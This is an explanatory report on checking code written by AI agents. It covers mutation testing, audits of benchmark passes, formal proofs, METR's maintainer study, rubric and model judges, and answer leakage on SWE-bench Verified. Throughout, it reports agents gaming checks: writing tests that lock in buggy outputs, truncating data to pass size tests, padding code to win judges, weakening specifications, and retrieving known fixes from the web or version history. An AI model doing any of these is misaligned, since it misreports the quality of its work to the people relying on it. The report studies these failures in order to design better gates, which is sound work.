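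Extra tests can become targets just as the original tests did. If the extra tests had been visible, the lookup-table compiler in SpecBench would have needed only more rows to pass them.

### Mutation testing

Nobody can tell from a pass rate whether a test suite is any good. Mutation testing measures this by planting small faults, called mutants, in working code and running the tests on each one. A test that fails has killed the mutant. If every test still passes, the mutant survives, and the suite has a hole. Here is a function that takes €10 off orders of €50 or more until a code expires:

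```python
def price(total, now, expires):
    if now < expires and total >= 50:
        return total - 10
    else:
        return total
```

Suppose it has two tests. An €80 order one hour before expiry should cost €70, and the same order one hour after expiry should cost €80. Together they run every line, so line coverage is 100%. Five mutants give a less flattering picture:

| Planted fault | Result |
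|---|---|
| `total - 10` becomes `total + 10` | Killed: the first test gets €90 |
| `and` becomes `or` | Killed: the second test gets €70 |
| The last line becomes `return 0` | Killed: the second test gets €0 |
| `now < expires` becomes `now <= expires` | Survives |
| `total >= 50` becomes `total > 50` | Survives |

The mutation score is three out of five, or 60%. The two surviving mutants show that the suite lacks tests for an order placed at the moment of expiry and an order of exactly €50.

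Some mutants are impossible to kill. If all prices are whole euros, changing `total >= 50` to `total > 49` makes no difference to any order. Such equivalent mutants waste the time of anyone who tries to write a test for them and have been one of the main obstacles to using the method on large programs.

Meta has used language models to work around this. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes a tool called ACH, which planted simulated privacy faults in code from seven of the company's platforms. It produced 4,660 candidate mutants and, from these, 571 new tests. Almost half of the tests (277) covered no new lines, so a team that judged tests by coverage would have discarded them. Engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed but judged only 36% relevant to privacy, so many were useful for other purposes. The agent that looked for equivalent mutants found 47%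 of them by itself and 96% after simple preprocessing of the code. With preprocessing, 95% of the mutants it flagged were equivalent.

The value of a high mutation score depends on the mutants. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024) stresses that mutants need to resemble real faults, but swapped operators may not resemble an agent's typical mistakes. Mutants are also made by altering existing code, so if an agent forgot to handle refunds, there is no refund code to alter and the mutation score can still be perfect.

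The score is also easy to game. Suppose the shop had asked for a discount on orders *over* €50, so that the `>=` in the function is a bug. An agent told to kill every mutant sees that `total > 50` survives. It runs the code on a €50 order, gets €40 and writes a test that expects €40. The score goes up, but the killed mutant was the correct program, and the new test will make the gate reject any fix for the bug. An agent can do this for a whole codebase by recording the current outputs as the expected ones. The expected values therefore have to come from the request, and preferably from somebody who has not read the code.

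### Tests aimed at one candidate

EvalPlus and UTBoost strengthen a test suite before any candidate arrives. TestJack, the system that Yao and colleagues built, reads a candidate that has already passed and looks for a requirement it violates. An agent first splits the prompt into separate requirements and notes which ones the existing tests cover. It then searches the patch for code the tests never run, for signs of cheating and for ordinary bugs, partly by mutation testing. For each suspected fault it writes a new test, which must satisfy three conditions:

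1. It checks something the prompt requires.
2. The developers' solution passes it.
3. The candidate fails it.

The first condition removes tests that check the developers' arbitrary choices, and the second removes tests with a wrong expected answer. Another agent rechecks the first condition using only the prompt. One surviving test is enough to refute a candidate.

In one task, an agent had to add a way of assigning several list elements at once. Its code changed the list while still reading from it, so reversing the list 1, 2, 3 in place would have produced 1, 2, 1. The official tests passed because they always took the new values from a separate list. Another task called for compressed snapshots, and its tests compared only their sizes. The agent made the snapshots smaller by cutting off the end of the compressed data, so they could not be decompressed.

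Yao and colleagues audited 4,487 passing runs by recent models and refuted 34.4%.

| Benchmark | Passing runs | Refuted | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% | 16.5% |

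The overall figure mostly reflects DeepSWE, which accounts for four-fifths of the refuted runs. Without it, the rate is 18.6%. The lower scores are still not the models' true scores, because TestJack examines only runs that passed. It can correct false accepts but not false rejects. On SWE-Bench Pro, Datacurve found nearly three times as many false rejects as false accepts, so the true score could well be higher than the original.

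The DeepSWE result is hard to reconcile with Datacurve's audit, which reported that DeepSWE's tests wrongly accepted a patch in 0.3% of runs. TestJack refuted patches in 19.9% of all DeepSWE runs, about 66 times as many. On SWE-Bench Pro the two audits are much closer, at 8.5% and 15%. Datacurve had a commercial reason to find few faults in its own benchmark, but the methods also differ. Its judge decided whether a patch solved the problem overall, while TestJack looks for any single violation. DeepSWE's reference solutions add 668 lines on average and SWE-Bench Pro's add 120, so DeepSWE patches have more requirements to violate. A reviewer could call a patch with one small omission a good solution and TestJack could refute it. Both judgments would be defensible, so a gate's owner has to decide which standard to apply.

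A full audit cost about $9 per passing run on the three benchmarks for which Yao and colleagues give costs. They also tried a cheaper version, which audits a few random runs for each task and reuses the resulting tests on the others. It found 72.4% of the full audit's refutations for 15.4% of the cost. But it refuted 63.6% of all passing runs, and the full audit agreed with only about half of these refutations. Yao and colleagues attribute this mainly to vague prompts, where a test that is fair to one solution can be unfair to another. The cheaper version is a reasonable way to choose runs to inspect more closely, but a gate that rejected everything it refuted would probably reject a lot of good code.

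Examining the actual candidate patches seems to matter a great deal. SWE-ABS, which strengthens tests in advance, partly with mutants of the developers' fix, caught only 9.9% of the runs that TestJack's full audit refuted. The comparison favours TestJack because it is based on TestJack's own verdicts, but the tests TestJack generated in advance caught only slightly more, at 13.4%.

The main obstacle to using TestJack as a promotion gate is that it needs a correct solution to check its tests against, which a team requesting a new feature doesn't have, unlike a benchmark. When an agent rewrites or speeds up existing code, the original code can serve as that solution. For new features, a person would have to confirm each failing test, which is still much less work than reading the whole patch.

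TestJack's tests can become targets too. If the gate shows the agent each failing test and lets it try again, the agent may fix only that case, and the search has to start over. Rejecting code without explanation slows this down but also makes honest mistakes harder to fix. One compromise is to show the agent the requirement it violated but not the test.

### Proof as a gate

However many tests a gate has, they cover only some of the possible inputs. A formal proof covers all of them, within stated limits. It needs a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do, and a proof checker, which confirms that every step follows. Until recently, such proofs took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that, in a collaboration with the startup Theorem, Claude proved security properties of the compiled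 code of 123 open-source libraries.

The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The project converted these tests into specifications, and Claude then proved that no input could cause a crash. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) says the guarantee is limited to 239 entry points, inputs under 64 MB, and a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Within those limits, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion.

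Proof has a great advantage for a gate that faces persistent agents, because a sound proof checker rejects every faulty proof, no matter how many an agent submits. The checker could contain a bug, however, and Keles (2026) notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that when people discuss new proofs, they now consider that a model may have exploited such a bug.

The weak point is the specification. An image library that returned a blank picture for every file would never crash, so it would satisfy a no-crash specification. People would notice this failure in the existing libraries in Anthropic's project because they already know how those libraries behave. The risk is greater when an agent writes new code, or patches old code until the proof goes through, because the easiest way to rule out crashes on difficult input is to refuse more of it. Richer specifications help but can still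 have gaps. For example, a natural specification for a compression program is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, but a program that copies its input unchanged meets this specification without making any file smaller.

If the same agent writes the specification and the code, it can also produce a valid proof that establishes nothing useful. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) separates three questions that people often confuse: whether the checker accepts the proof, whether the proof refers to the specification at all, and whether the specification captures what someone wanted. It proposes an automatic check for the second, but acknowledges that the check would miss a condition defined as always true.

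*Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an example of a specification that looks reasonable but is nearly useless. The function should swap the case of a letter and leave other characters unchanged. The model's specification covers only lowercase input and requires only that the result be a capital letter, so a function that turned every lowercase letter into Q would satisfy it. The checker accepted both this specification and an empty one.

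Mutants, which are copies of the code with planted faults, can expose such weakness because a good specification should make their proofs fail. For the case-swapping function, an exact specification caught 94% of 33 mutants, the model's caught 36% and the empty one 9%. The empty one scored above zero only because the checker could not complete a routine range check on mutated code. Without guidance, models tend to write weak conditions. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) had Qwen2.5-Coder-32B add assertions to correct programs. The assertions scored 0.89 for valid syntax but only 0.26 for rejecting faulty versions of the programs. A typical one stated that a list's length was at least zero.

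The problem is worse when the code is wrong. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that a model may then write a specification that is too weak to expose the error or that copies it from the code, and that better prompting did not fully prevent this. The test that expected €40 failed in the same way, but here the wrong code also comes with a proof that it meets the specification.

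Keles therefore wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the model of the system. They work for a company that sells verification, but the evidence on model-written specifications supports their argument. In a gate, this means a person should read the specification, which is usually far shorter than the proof, and the agent should not be able to edit it.

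Even careful readers will miss cases that a requirement leaves undefined. "The code expires at midnight in the customer's time zone" looks exact enough to prove, but Lebanon has no midnight on the night its clocks move forward, because they go from 00:00 straight to 01:00. A proof would have to cover every customer and every night, including that one, so somebody has to decide when the shop wants the code to expire.

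## METR's maintainer study: code that passes but would not be merged

Tests and proofs can only show how code behaves. Maintainers, who decide which changes to merge and have to work with them afterwards, also care whether code is readable, follows the project's conventions and reuses existing code. In March 2026, METR published a study of how much these other demands matter. Maintainers reviewed AI-written changes that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests and would have refused to merge roughly half of them.

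METR recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The oldest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5 (late 2025).

The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally do, and METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch. They either accepted the patch or requested changes and gave their main reason. As allowances for the agents, METR removed debugging files they had left behind, and it asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests because the agents' instructions had not called for proper ones.

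METR counted most changes that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected without sending them to maintainers. To check this shortcut, METR had maintainers review 31 failing changes across 27 tasks, and they found valid work on only one task. This rate of false rejects is much lower than the one Datacurve found in SWE-Bench Pro, though METR did not choose the 31 changes at random.

### The human baseline

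Reviewers are inconsistent, and a strict one will reject good human work too. METR therefore mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR divides every merge rate by this baseline, so a raw rate of 34% becomes an adjusted rate of 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human changes pass the tests.

Averaged over the five models, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7). The unadjusted gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 34% after adjustment. Maintainers therefore rejected about 60% of the passing changes, or 42% after adjustment. METR's figure of "roughly half" lies between the two.

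METR's error margins leave out the uncertainty in the baseline. With only 47 human changes, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be between 55% and 81%. Across that range, the adjusted share of passing changes that maintainers would refuse runs from 28% to 51%.

Dividing by the baseline also assumes that maintainers sometimes refuse good changes but never accept bad ones. If they accept one bad change in ten, a raw rate of 34% means that only 41% of the changes are good. The agents' adjusted rates could also be too low, because maintainers may have recognised some human changes as code already in their project and accepted them without proper review, which would make the baseline too high.

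METR found a similar result with a more lenient standard. The maintainers rated each change's progress towards being mergeable, and about 85% of the human-written changes got at least 80% of the way. When METR counted changes that reached 80% as successes, the agents' adjusted scores were still about half their test scores.

### Why maintainers refused

Some of the refused changes did not fix the bug or introduced new ones, and others broke unrelated code. These are ordinary false accepts, which better tests could have prevented. The rest mostly had poor code quality, such as being needlessly long or ignoring the project's conventions.

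The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults in its passing changes. Maintainers accepted few more changes from Claude Opus 4 than from 3.7 Sonnet, though many of Opus 4's failures were now in code quality alone. GPT-5 and Opus 4 had almost the same number of passing changes in the review (61 and 60), so a gate that only ran the tests would have rated them about equal, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

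METR also estimated the task length, in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant that maintainers would merge the code. These figures are uncertain because the benchmark has few long tasks.

The gap between test scores and adjusted merge rates was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest changes, so its larger gap could reflect a demanding project or a demanding reviewer.

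### Trends and limits

It is unclear from the study whether the gap between test scores and merge rates is widening. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5, and METR treats this as weak evidence. Among models that led the benchmark at release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than test scores.

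METR does not conclude that agents cannot write mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises. Better instructions might also have solved many of the problems. The review was somewhat artificial, since the issues were old and the maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is now more than a year old, so the rates may not hold for current models.

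The agents' having only one attempt matters less for evaluating a promotion gate than for judging the agents themselves. A gate that merges whatever passes its tests gives no review comments either, so users get the same kind of unrevised code that METR's maintainers reviewed.

### The earlier study

METR had tried a smaller version of this study in August 2025, with 18 tasks from two open-source libraries, stdlib-js and Hypothesis. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' hidden tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's own researchers then reviewed one attempt on each of 15 tasks and judged none of the attempts ready to merge.

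Eleven of those 15 had failed the tests, so only four bear on whether passing code can be merged. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one had a functional error. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one. The original developers had averaged 1.3 hours per task across the full set, so even the passing attempts left a good deal of work.

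Missing tests counted against the agent in the 2025 study but not in the 2026 one. The 2025 changes were also much bigger, with the human versions averaging over 500 lines, compared with 17 in 2026.

One of the four passing changes added a function that splits text by visible characters, so that a family emoji made of several codes stays whole. The developers' 26 test cases were thorough, and METR considered the agent's core code functionally identical to the human version. But the agent wrote its own code to count characters although the library already had a function for this, and it added unnecessary type checks. The agent's tests, documentation and formatting were also inadequate.

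### A fault that no test can show

Duplicated code can look like a matter of taste until somebody has to change it. Suppose the online shop already has a function that works out a customer's time zone, and the order-tracking page uses it. The agent that fixes the discount codes overlooks this function and repeats its rule:

```python
# Already in the shop's code
def customer_timezone(customer):
    return ZONES[customer.address.region]

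# Added by the agent
def is_expired(code, customer, now):
    zone = ZONES[customer.address.region]
    return now >= end_of_day(code.last_day, zone)
```

A maintainer would ask the agent to write `zone = customer_timezone(customer)` instead. Both versions give the same answer for every customer at every moment, so no test or proof of the program's behaviour can distinguish them.

The next month, the shop lets customers choose their own time zone, and an engineer updates `customer_timezone`. A customer with a Paris address who picks New York time now sees orders in New York time, but the discount still ends at midnight in Paris, six hours early. The old tests still pass because none of the customers in them has chosen a time zone. Refusing the original change would have taken one comment and a one-line edit.

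### FrontierCode's rubric

To catch faults like this automatically, a gate has to examine the code as well as run it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark that tries to do this, built by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Cognition had more than 20 open-source maintainers turn their own standards into a rubric, or list of grading criteria, for each of 150 tasks. Each task took a maintainer over 40 hours.

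| Quality | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Runs hidden tests, which a language model may first adapt to the names the agent chose |
| No damage elsewhere, clean build and style | Runs the project's own commands |
| Useful new tests | Runs the agent's tests on the old code, where they must fail |
| Limited scope | Restricts which files and how many lines the agent may change, sometimes with a model's help |
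| Code quality | Has a language model grade the change against a written criterion |

Adapting the tests keeps an agent from failing because it could not have guessed the function name `expiry_in_zone`. But a model that is allowed to edit tests could remove a genuine failure along with a superficial one. The check on new tests is useful but easy to satisfy. A test that calls a new function and ignores the result will fail on the old code only because the function does not exist there. Mutation testing would expose such a test.

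Some criteria are blockers, and a change that fails any of them scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted total of the criteria it meets. In the discount example, suppose reusing `customer_timezone` carries a tenth of the weight and the agent's change meets every other criterion. The change scores 90% if reuse is an ordinary criterion and zero if it is a blocker. The score therefore depends heavily on which faults the maintainer considers unacceptable.

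Lu and colleagues give a real case from a C++ project in which the task was to create a function, `LOG_WARNING`, and use it for every warning in the program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. Users see the same text, but if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING` to send warnings to a file, only the first line will go there. This counts as a blocker under the rubric.

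The researchers also tried to break their rubrics before using them. Each author wrote a deliberately wrong or lazy solution that might pass, then a valid but unusual one that might fail, and Devin looked for further exploits. The author then wrote four solutions of different quality to check that the scores covered the full range. Any team with a model judge could use the same procedure.

There is less evidence that the rubrics predict real merge decisions. Lu and colleagues say that maintainers would approve any change that meets them, but their announcement includes no blind comparison with maintainers' decisions. METR's maintainers refused about a third of the human changes that their own projects had merged, so one maintainer's rubric may predict a colleague's decision poorly. Lu and colleagues also report that FrontierCode's rate of false accepts is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, but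 elsewhere in the announcement they give the same figure for false accepts and false rejects combined.

### New versions and a model trained by the benchmark's maker

Agents in FrontierCode may use the internet, where some of the original fixes are public. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a run in the next version scores zero if the graders flag it for consulting a source that contains the solution. Agents may still use the internet for ordinary purposes, such as reading documentation. This is fairer than a complete ban, but the graders must be able to distinguish the two kinds of use in a log of the agent's actions.

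Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, meaning that an agent should meet requirements it has to infer. For example, if a prompt reports a bug in one function and a similar function has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

Cognition also trains coding models, so it has a reason to optimise for its own benchmark. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) put that model's score on the 100 hardest tasks of version 1.1 first among its results. Version 2.0 offers a rough test of whether the score was inflated:

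| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Cognition made SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further, and the gains from that training seem to have carried over to the new tasks. Both models' scores fell by about the same amount, and SWE-2's lead over Kimi K3 was 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 on the new one. The extra training therefore doesn't seem to have caused a Goodhart's law effect, even though SWE-2 dropped from third place to fifth among these six. A team that updates its own gate can check for this effect by comparing a tuned agent with the model it started from on both the old and new gates.

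FrontierCode is more recent than METR's study, but its scores are not merge rates, because they include partial credit and its standard may be stricter than the one maintainers apply. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition's audits repeatedly found missed edge cases in the originals. Some of the merged human changes might therefore fail the rubric. Grading them blind alongside the agents' work, as METR did, would show how many fail.

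### How judges go wrong

A model judge can assess qualities that tests miss, but an agent can learn what the judge rewards. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes training a model to write web pages, with judges' scores as the reward. When the judges were given only source code or screenshots, the model learned to write longer and longer code, which raised its scores. When a judge was instead given recordings of a program clicking the page's buttons and filling in its forms, the code length stayed stable and the pages did better on a separate test.

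Judging a program by using it is a good defence for web pages, but it cannot reveal faults like the repeated time-zone rule. To find those, the judge has to read the source, which the agent can pad. A gate can limit padding by capping the size of a change, as FrontierCode does.

The Qwen researchers also built an agent to judge whole software projects, and it was often too lenient. It sometimes read the code without running it, fixed a bug before grading the project, relied on tests supplied by the code's writer, or explained away a failure as acceptable behaviour. A gate can prevent some of these mistakes by giving the judge a read-only copy and requiring it to write its own tests.

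Clearer instructions helped the judge up to a point. The researchers gave it up to four versions of each project and checked how often it picked the one with the best test score. Successive prompt revisions raised this rate from 57.9% to 67.4%, but a still more detailed prompt lowered it to 59.6%. Even the improvement was smaller than these rates suggest, because wrong choices became worse on average. On a scale from 0 to 1, the chosen version fell short of the best one by an average of 0.086 with the first prompt and 0.089 with the most accurate one.

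This experiment treats test scores as the right answer. That is reasonable for checking whether a judge notices broken code, but wrong for measuring code quality, because a judge that agreed perfectly with the tests would accept every change that METR's maintainers refused.

Judges can also miss the same faults as the writer. Suppose the tests miss 20% of faulty changes and the judge misses 20% too. If their mistakes are independent, 4% of faulty changes get past both. If the same model wrote the code, the tests and the verdict, and it misread the request the same way each time, up to 20% could get past both.

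In the paper, a monitor checked agents' commands for shortcuts, such as searching for the original fix. Penalising these shortcuts during training lowered the average pass rate on three benchmarks from 68.8% to 61.1%, but raised the share of attempts that passed without a flagged shortcut from 40.2% to 60.5%. Pass rate alone would therefore have favoured the worse model. However, the same monitor determined both the penalty and which passes counted as clean, so passes that used shortcuts it missed were also counted as clean. The researchers tried to reduce these misses by regularly reviewing new attempts and adding the shortcuts they found.

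### Calibrating a judge against maintainers

A judge can be right on average and still be unreliable about a single change. In another of the Qwen Team's experiments, judges with detailed rubrics ranked eight models much as people did (rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). On 15,698 individual comparisons, they agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time, although ties may have lowered that figure. The judge that ranked the models better did worse on the individual comparisons. Agreement on individual comparisons matters more for a promotion gate, because it decides on one candidate at a time.

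The most direct way to find a judge's error rate is to copy METR's method. A team collects changes that have passed its tests, removes the authors' names and has maintainers decide which they would merge. Suppose the maintainers accept 80 out of 200, close to the raw rate in METR's study. The judge grades the same 200 changes and accepts 64 of the 80 good ones and 24 of the 120 bad ones. About 73% of the changes it accepts are mergeable, compared with 40% of those that passed the tests. Its false-accept rate is 24 out of 120, or 20%, but with a sample this small the true rate could be from about 14% to 28%.

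The team should tune the judge's instructions on changes outside the sample, or the result will overstate how often the judge agrees with maintainers. The sample should also include some previously merged human-written changes, and two maintainers should review part of it independently. If they agree on only 80% of changes, requiring 95% agreement from the judge makes little sense.

Teams without time for this can start with comments their engineers have already made. The Qwen researchers had a model label engineers' replies to a coding assistant. Of the replies after the opening requests, 20% were negative, 3.5% were positive and the rest were neutral. The model was highly confident about 82% of the negative labels but only 19% of the neutral ones. Complaints are therefore fairly good examples of bad work, but the lack of a complaint is poor evidence that an engineer approved.

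Any error rate measured this way applies to agents that have not yet adapted to the judge. Once agents revise their code in response to its verdicts, more bad changes will get through, and a fixed sample of old changes cannot show the increase. Maintainers therefore need to keep reviewing a random sample of the changes the judge accepts. If it accepts 1,000 changes a month and maintainers review 50, a rise in bad changes from 27% to 50% would increase the number they reject from 13 or 14 to about 25.

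## SWE-bench Verified: how the answers leaked

Accurate tests and a well-calibrated judge are of little use if the agent has access to the answers. SWE-bench Verified was the standard measure of coding agents for about eighteen months, but some of its answers were in models' training data, and agents could look up others while they worked.

### From launch to withdrawal

The original SWE-bench (2023) contains 2,294 tasks taken from bug reports and merged fixes in 12 public Python projects. Many of the tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had 93 software developers screen a sample. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), a task was removed if any of its three reviewers raised a serious complaint. The screening removed 68.3% of the sample, and 500 of the remaining tasks became SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

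When SWE-bench Verified launched, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of its tasks. AI companies soon made the score a standard part of their announcements, and by early 2026 the best score was 80.9%. OpenAI had warned from the start that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks, because they came from public projects.

OpenAI first noticed signs of this in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One came from Django, a framework for building websites. Its tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not ask for. Faulty tests like these favor models that remember the original code. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1, and it wrote one.

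OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same, but Anthropic continued. A June table in R&D World (2026) lists 95.5% for Mythos 5 and 95.0% for Fable 5, but no score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI's audit had found serious faults in 82 of the 500 tasks, so Mythos 5 must have passed at least about 60 of those 82 to reach 95.5%. Either the model had memorized or guessed details that the task descriptions leave out, or OpenAI's reviewers overestimated how hard the tasks are, but the score alone doesn't show which.

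### Asking models what they remember

To find out how far the leak extended, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three other models on every task. GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, tests and real fix. It then had 15 turns to draw out details, and it could change its approach after each reply or write the first words of the other model's answer. A judge model graded how much new information about the task each reply contained. GPT-5's prompts might have given away the answers, so a second judge checked the strongest cases for this.

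OpenAI published one example for each model. GPT-5.2 was given a task ID and part of a sentence saying that Django's login function should not query the database when the username is missing. It reproduced the condition in the real fix exactly, including a check for a missing password that the hint did not mention. OpenAI calls this answer the exact fix, but the condition is in the wrong place. When the username is missing, Django's function first looks for it under other names, such as an email field, and the real fix checks the condition after that step. GPT-5.2's patch checks it before, so it would reject people who log in with an email address passed in that field.

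Claude Opus 4.5 received the ID and subject of a task from Astropy, an astronomy library. It named the right file and function and quoted a two-line comment and four lines of code word for word. The fix deleted those lines, which were already in the public library before the fix and which any agent working on the task could read in the repository. This shows that Opus 4.5 had memorised part of Astropy's source code, but it is weak evidence that the model had seen the fix.

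Gemini 3 Flash received only an ID, which contains a project name and a number. It described the bug, which let usernames end with a line break, and wrote out the corrected pattern with the file name and line numbers. This is the most convincing of the three examples, because nothing in the question revealed what the task was about.

These examples prove that the models had seen particular tasks, but OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model could recall. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to count them in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They revealed each bug report to a model piece by piece, and human experts judged whether its replies contained details not yet revealed. Every model tested showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks. Naming the right file counted as recall, though someone who knows Django well could often do that from the bug report alone. The models recalled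 parts of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18% of tasks.

A model's failure to recite a fix when asked proves little about whether the fix was in its training data. Having seen the fix may still make it easier to write when the model is given the surrounding code.

### How much memory adds to a score

Even a complete list of memorised tasks would not give the size of the inflation. Suppose a model solves a share *u* of tasks it has never seen, has memorised a share *m* of the benchmark, and always passes the memorised tasks. If those tasks are no easier or harder than the rest, then

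score = *m* + (1 − *m*)*u*.

A model that solves 60% of unseen tasks and has memorised 40% of the set scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76, or 76%. Memorisation adds only 16 points because the model would have solved most of the memorised tasks anyway. A model that solves 90% of unseen tasks would gain 4 points from the same leak.

Other assumptions about the memorised tasks give very different scores for the same model:

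| The memorised 40% of tasks | Score |
|---|---|
| Are all tasks the model would have solved anyway | 60% |
| Are typical, and memory raises success on them from 60% to 80% | 68% |
| Are typical, and memory always works | 76% |
| Include every task the model would otherwise have failed | 100% |

The `edit_only` task suggests that the last row is at least somewhat plausible. Memory helps most when the tests require something the description omits, because a solver that doesn't rely on memory usually fails those tasks.

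Chen and colleagues came closer to measuring the inflation by disguising the code. They renamed each project's own files, classes and functions consistently, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reworded the bug report, reordered functions and rewrote the code near the bug, without changing what the program did. A model that relies on having seen Django should do worse on the disguised version.

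| Model | Original code | Disguised code | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

Gemini's drop in score is not comparable with the others', because the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. For the other three models, renaming alone lowered the score by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the bug report lowered it by at most 2. The agents also had to explore much more. On one Django task, an agent took 37 actions with the original code and 217 with the disguised code, and submitted the same patch both times.

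To check whether the disguise simply makes every task harder, Chen and colleagues tried it on 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model scored 17.27% with and without it. This supports their reading, but 17.27% is only 19 tasks, so a drop of a quarter, like this model's on SWE-bench Verified, would have been only four or five tasks.

If *u* is the disguised score and *m* is the 18% of fixes that were recalled, the formula predicts an original score of 47.2% for GPT-5.4-mini and 72.8% for DeepSeek, almost exactly their actual scores. It predicts 47.7% for GPT 5.1, which got 44.6%. The agreement may be partly luck, since 18% is only a minimum for each model. The disguise also removes the advantage of knowing the project, which is legitimate. A programmer who has used Django for years fixes its bugs faster. If a company's agents will work on Django, familiarity with Django is part of the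 ability the company wants to measure.

### Answers within reach of the agent

Agents can also find answers while they work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, calls this solution contamination and points out that it can happen even on tasks newer than the model.

One source of leaked answers was the repository's version history, which still included the fix in some copies of the tasks. Members of the SWE-bench team called this a bug on Hacker News and said they had repaired it. They added that it seemed to affect only recent models, perhaps because of how those models were trained. In the best-known case, IQuest-Coder-V1 had a claimed score of 81.4%. Machine Herald (2026) reports that the model had copied the answer from the history in 24.4% of its runs, yet its corrected score was 76.2%, only about 5 points lower.

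Answers also leaked through the web. CAISI had allowed internet access so that agents could install the software their tasks needed. When it searched its old logs, it found that OpenAI's o3 had twice used this access to read a newer version of the library it was supposed to repair. In their November 2025 summary of the results, Hamin and Edelman report that such cases made up at least 0.1% of CAISI's SWE-bench Verified logs.

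Later models looked up answers far more often. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit at Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own models. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort found the fix on the web in 57% of runs and in the version history in 9%. Of its successes, 63% used a retrieved fix. When Cursor removed the version history and restricted network access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

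Opus 4.8 therefore solved about 55% of all tasks with a retrieved fix, but closing the leaks lowered its score by only 14 points. If the restrictions didn't lower the score in any other way, the model could solve about three-quarters of those tasks without retrieving a fix. Some of the drop may come from losing legitimate web use, such as reading documentation, in which case the model could solve even more of them.

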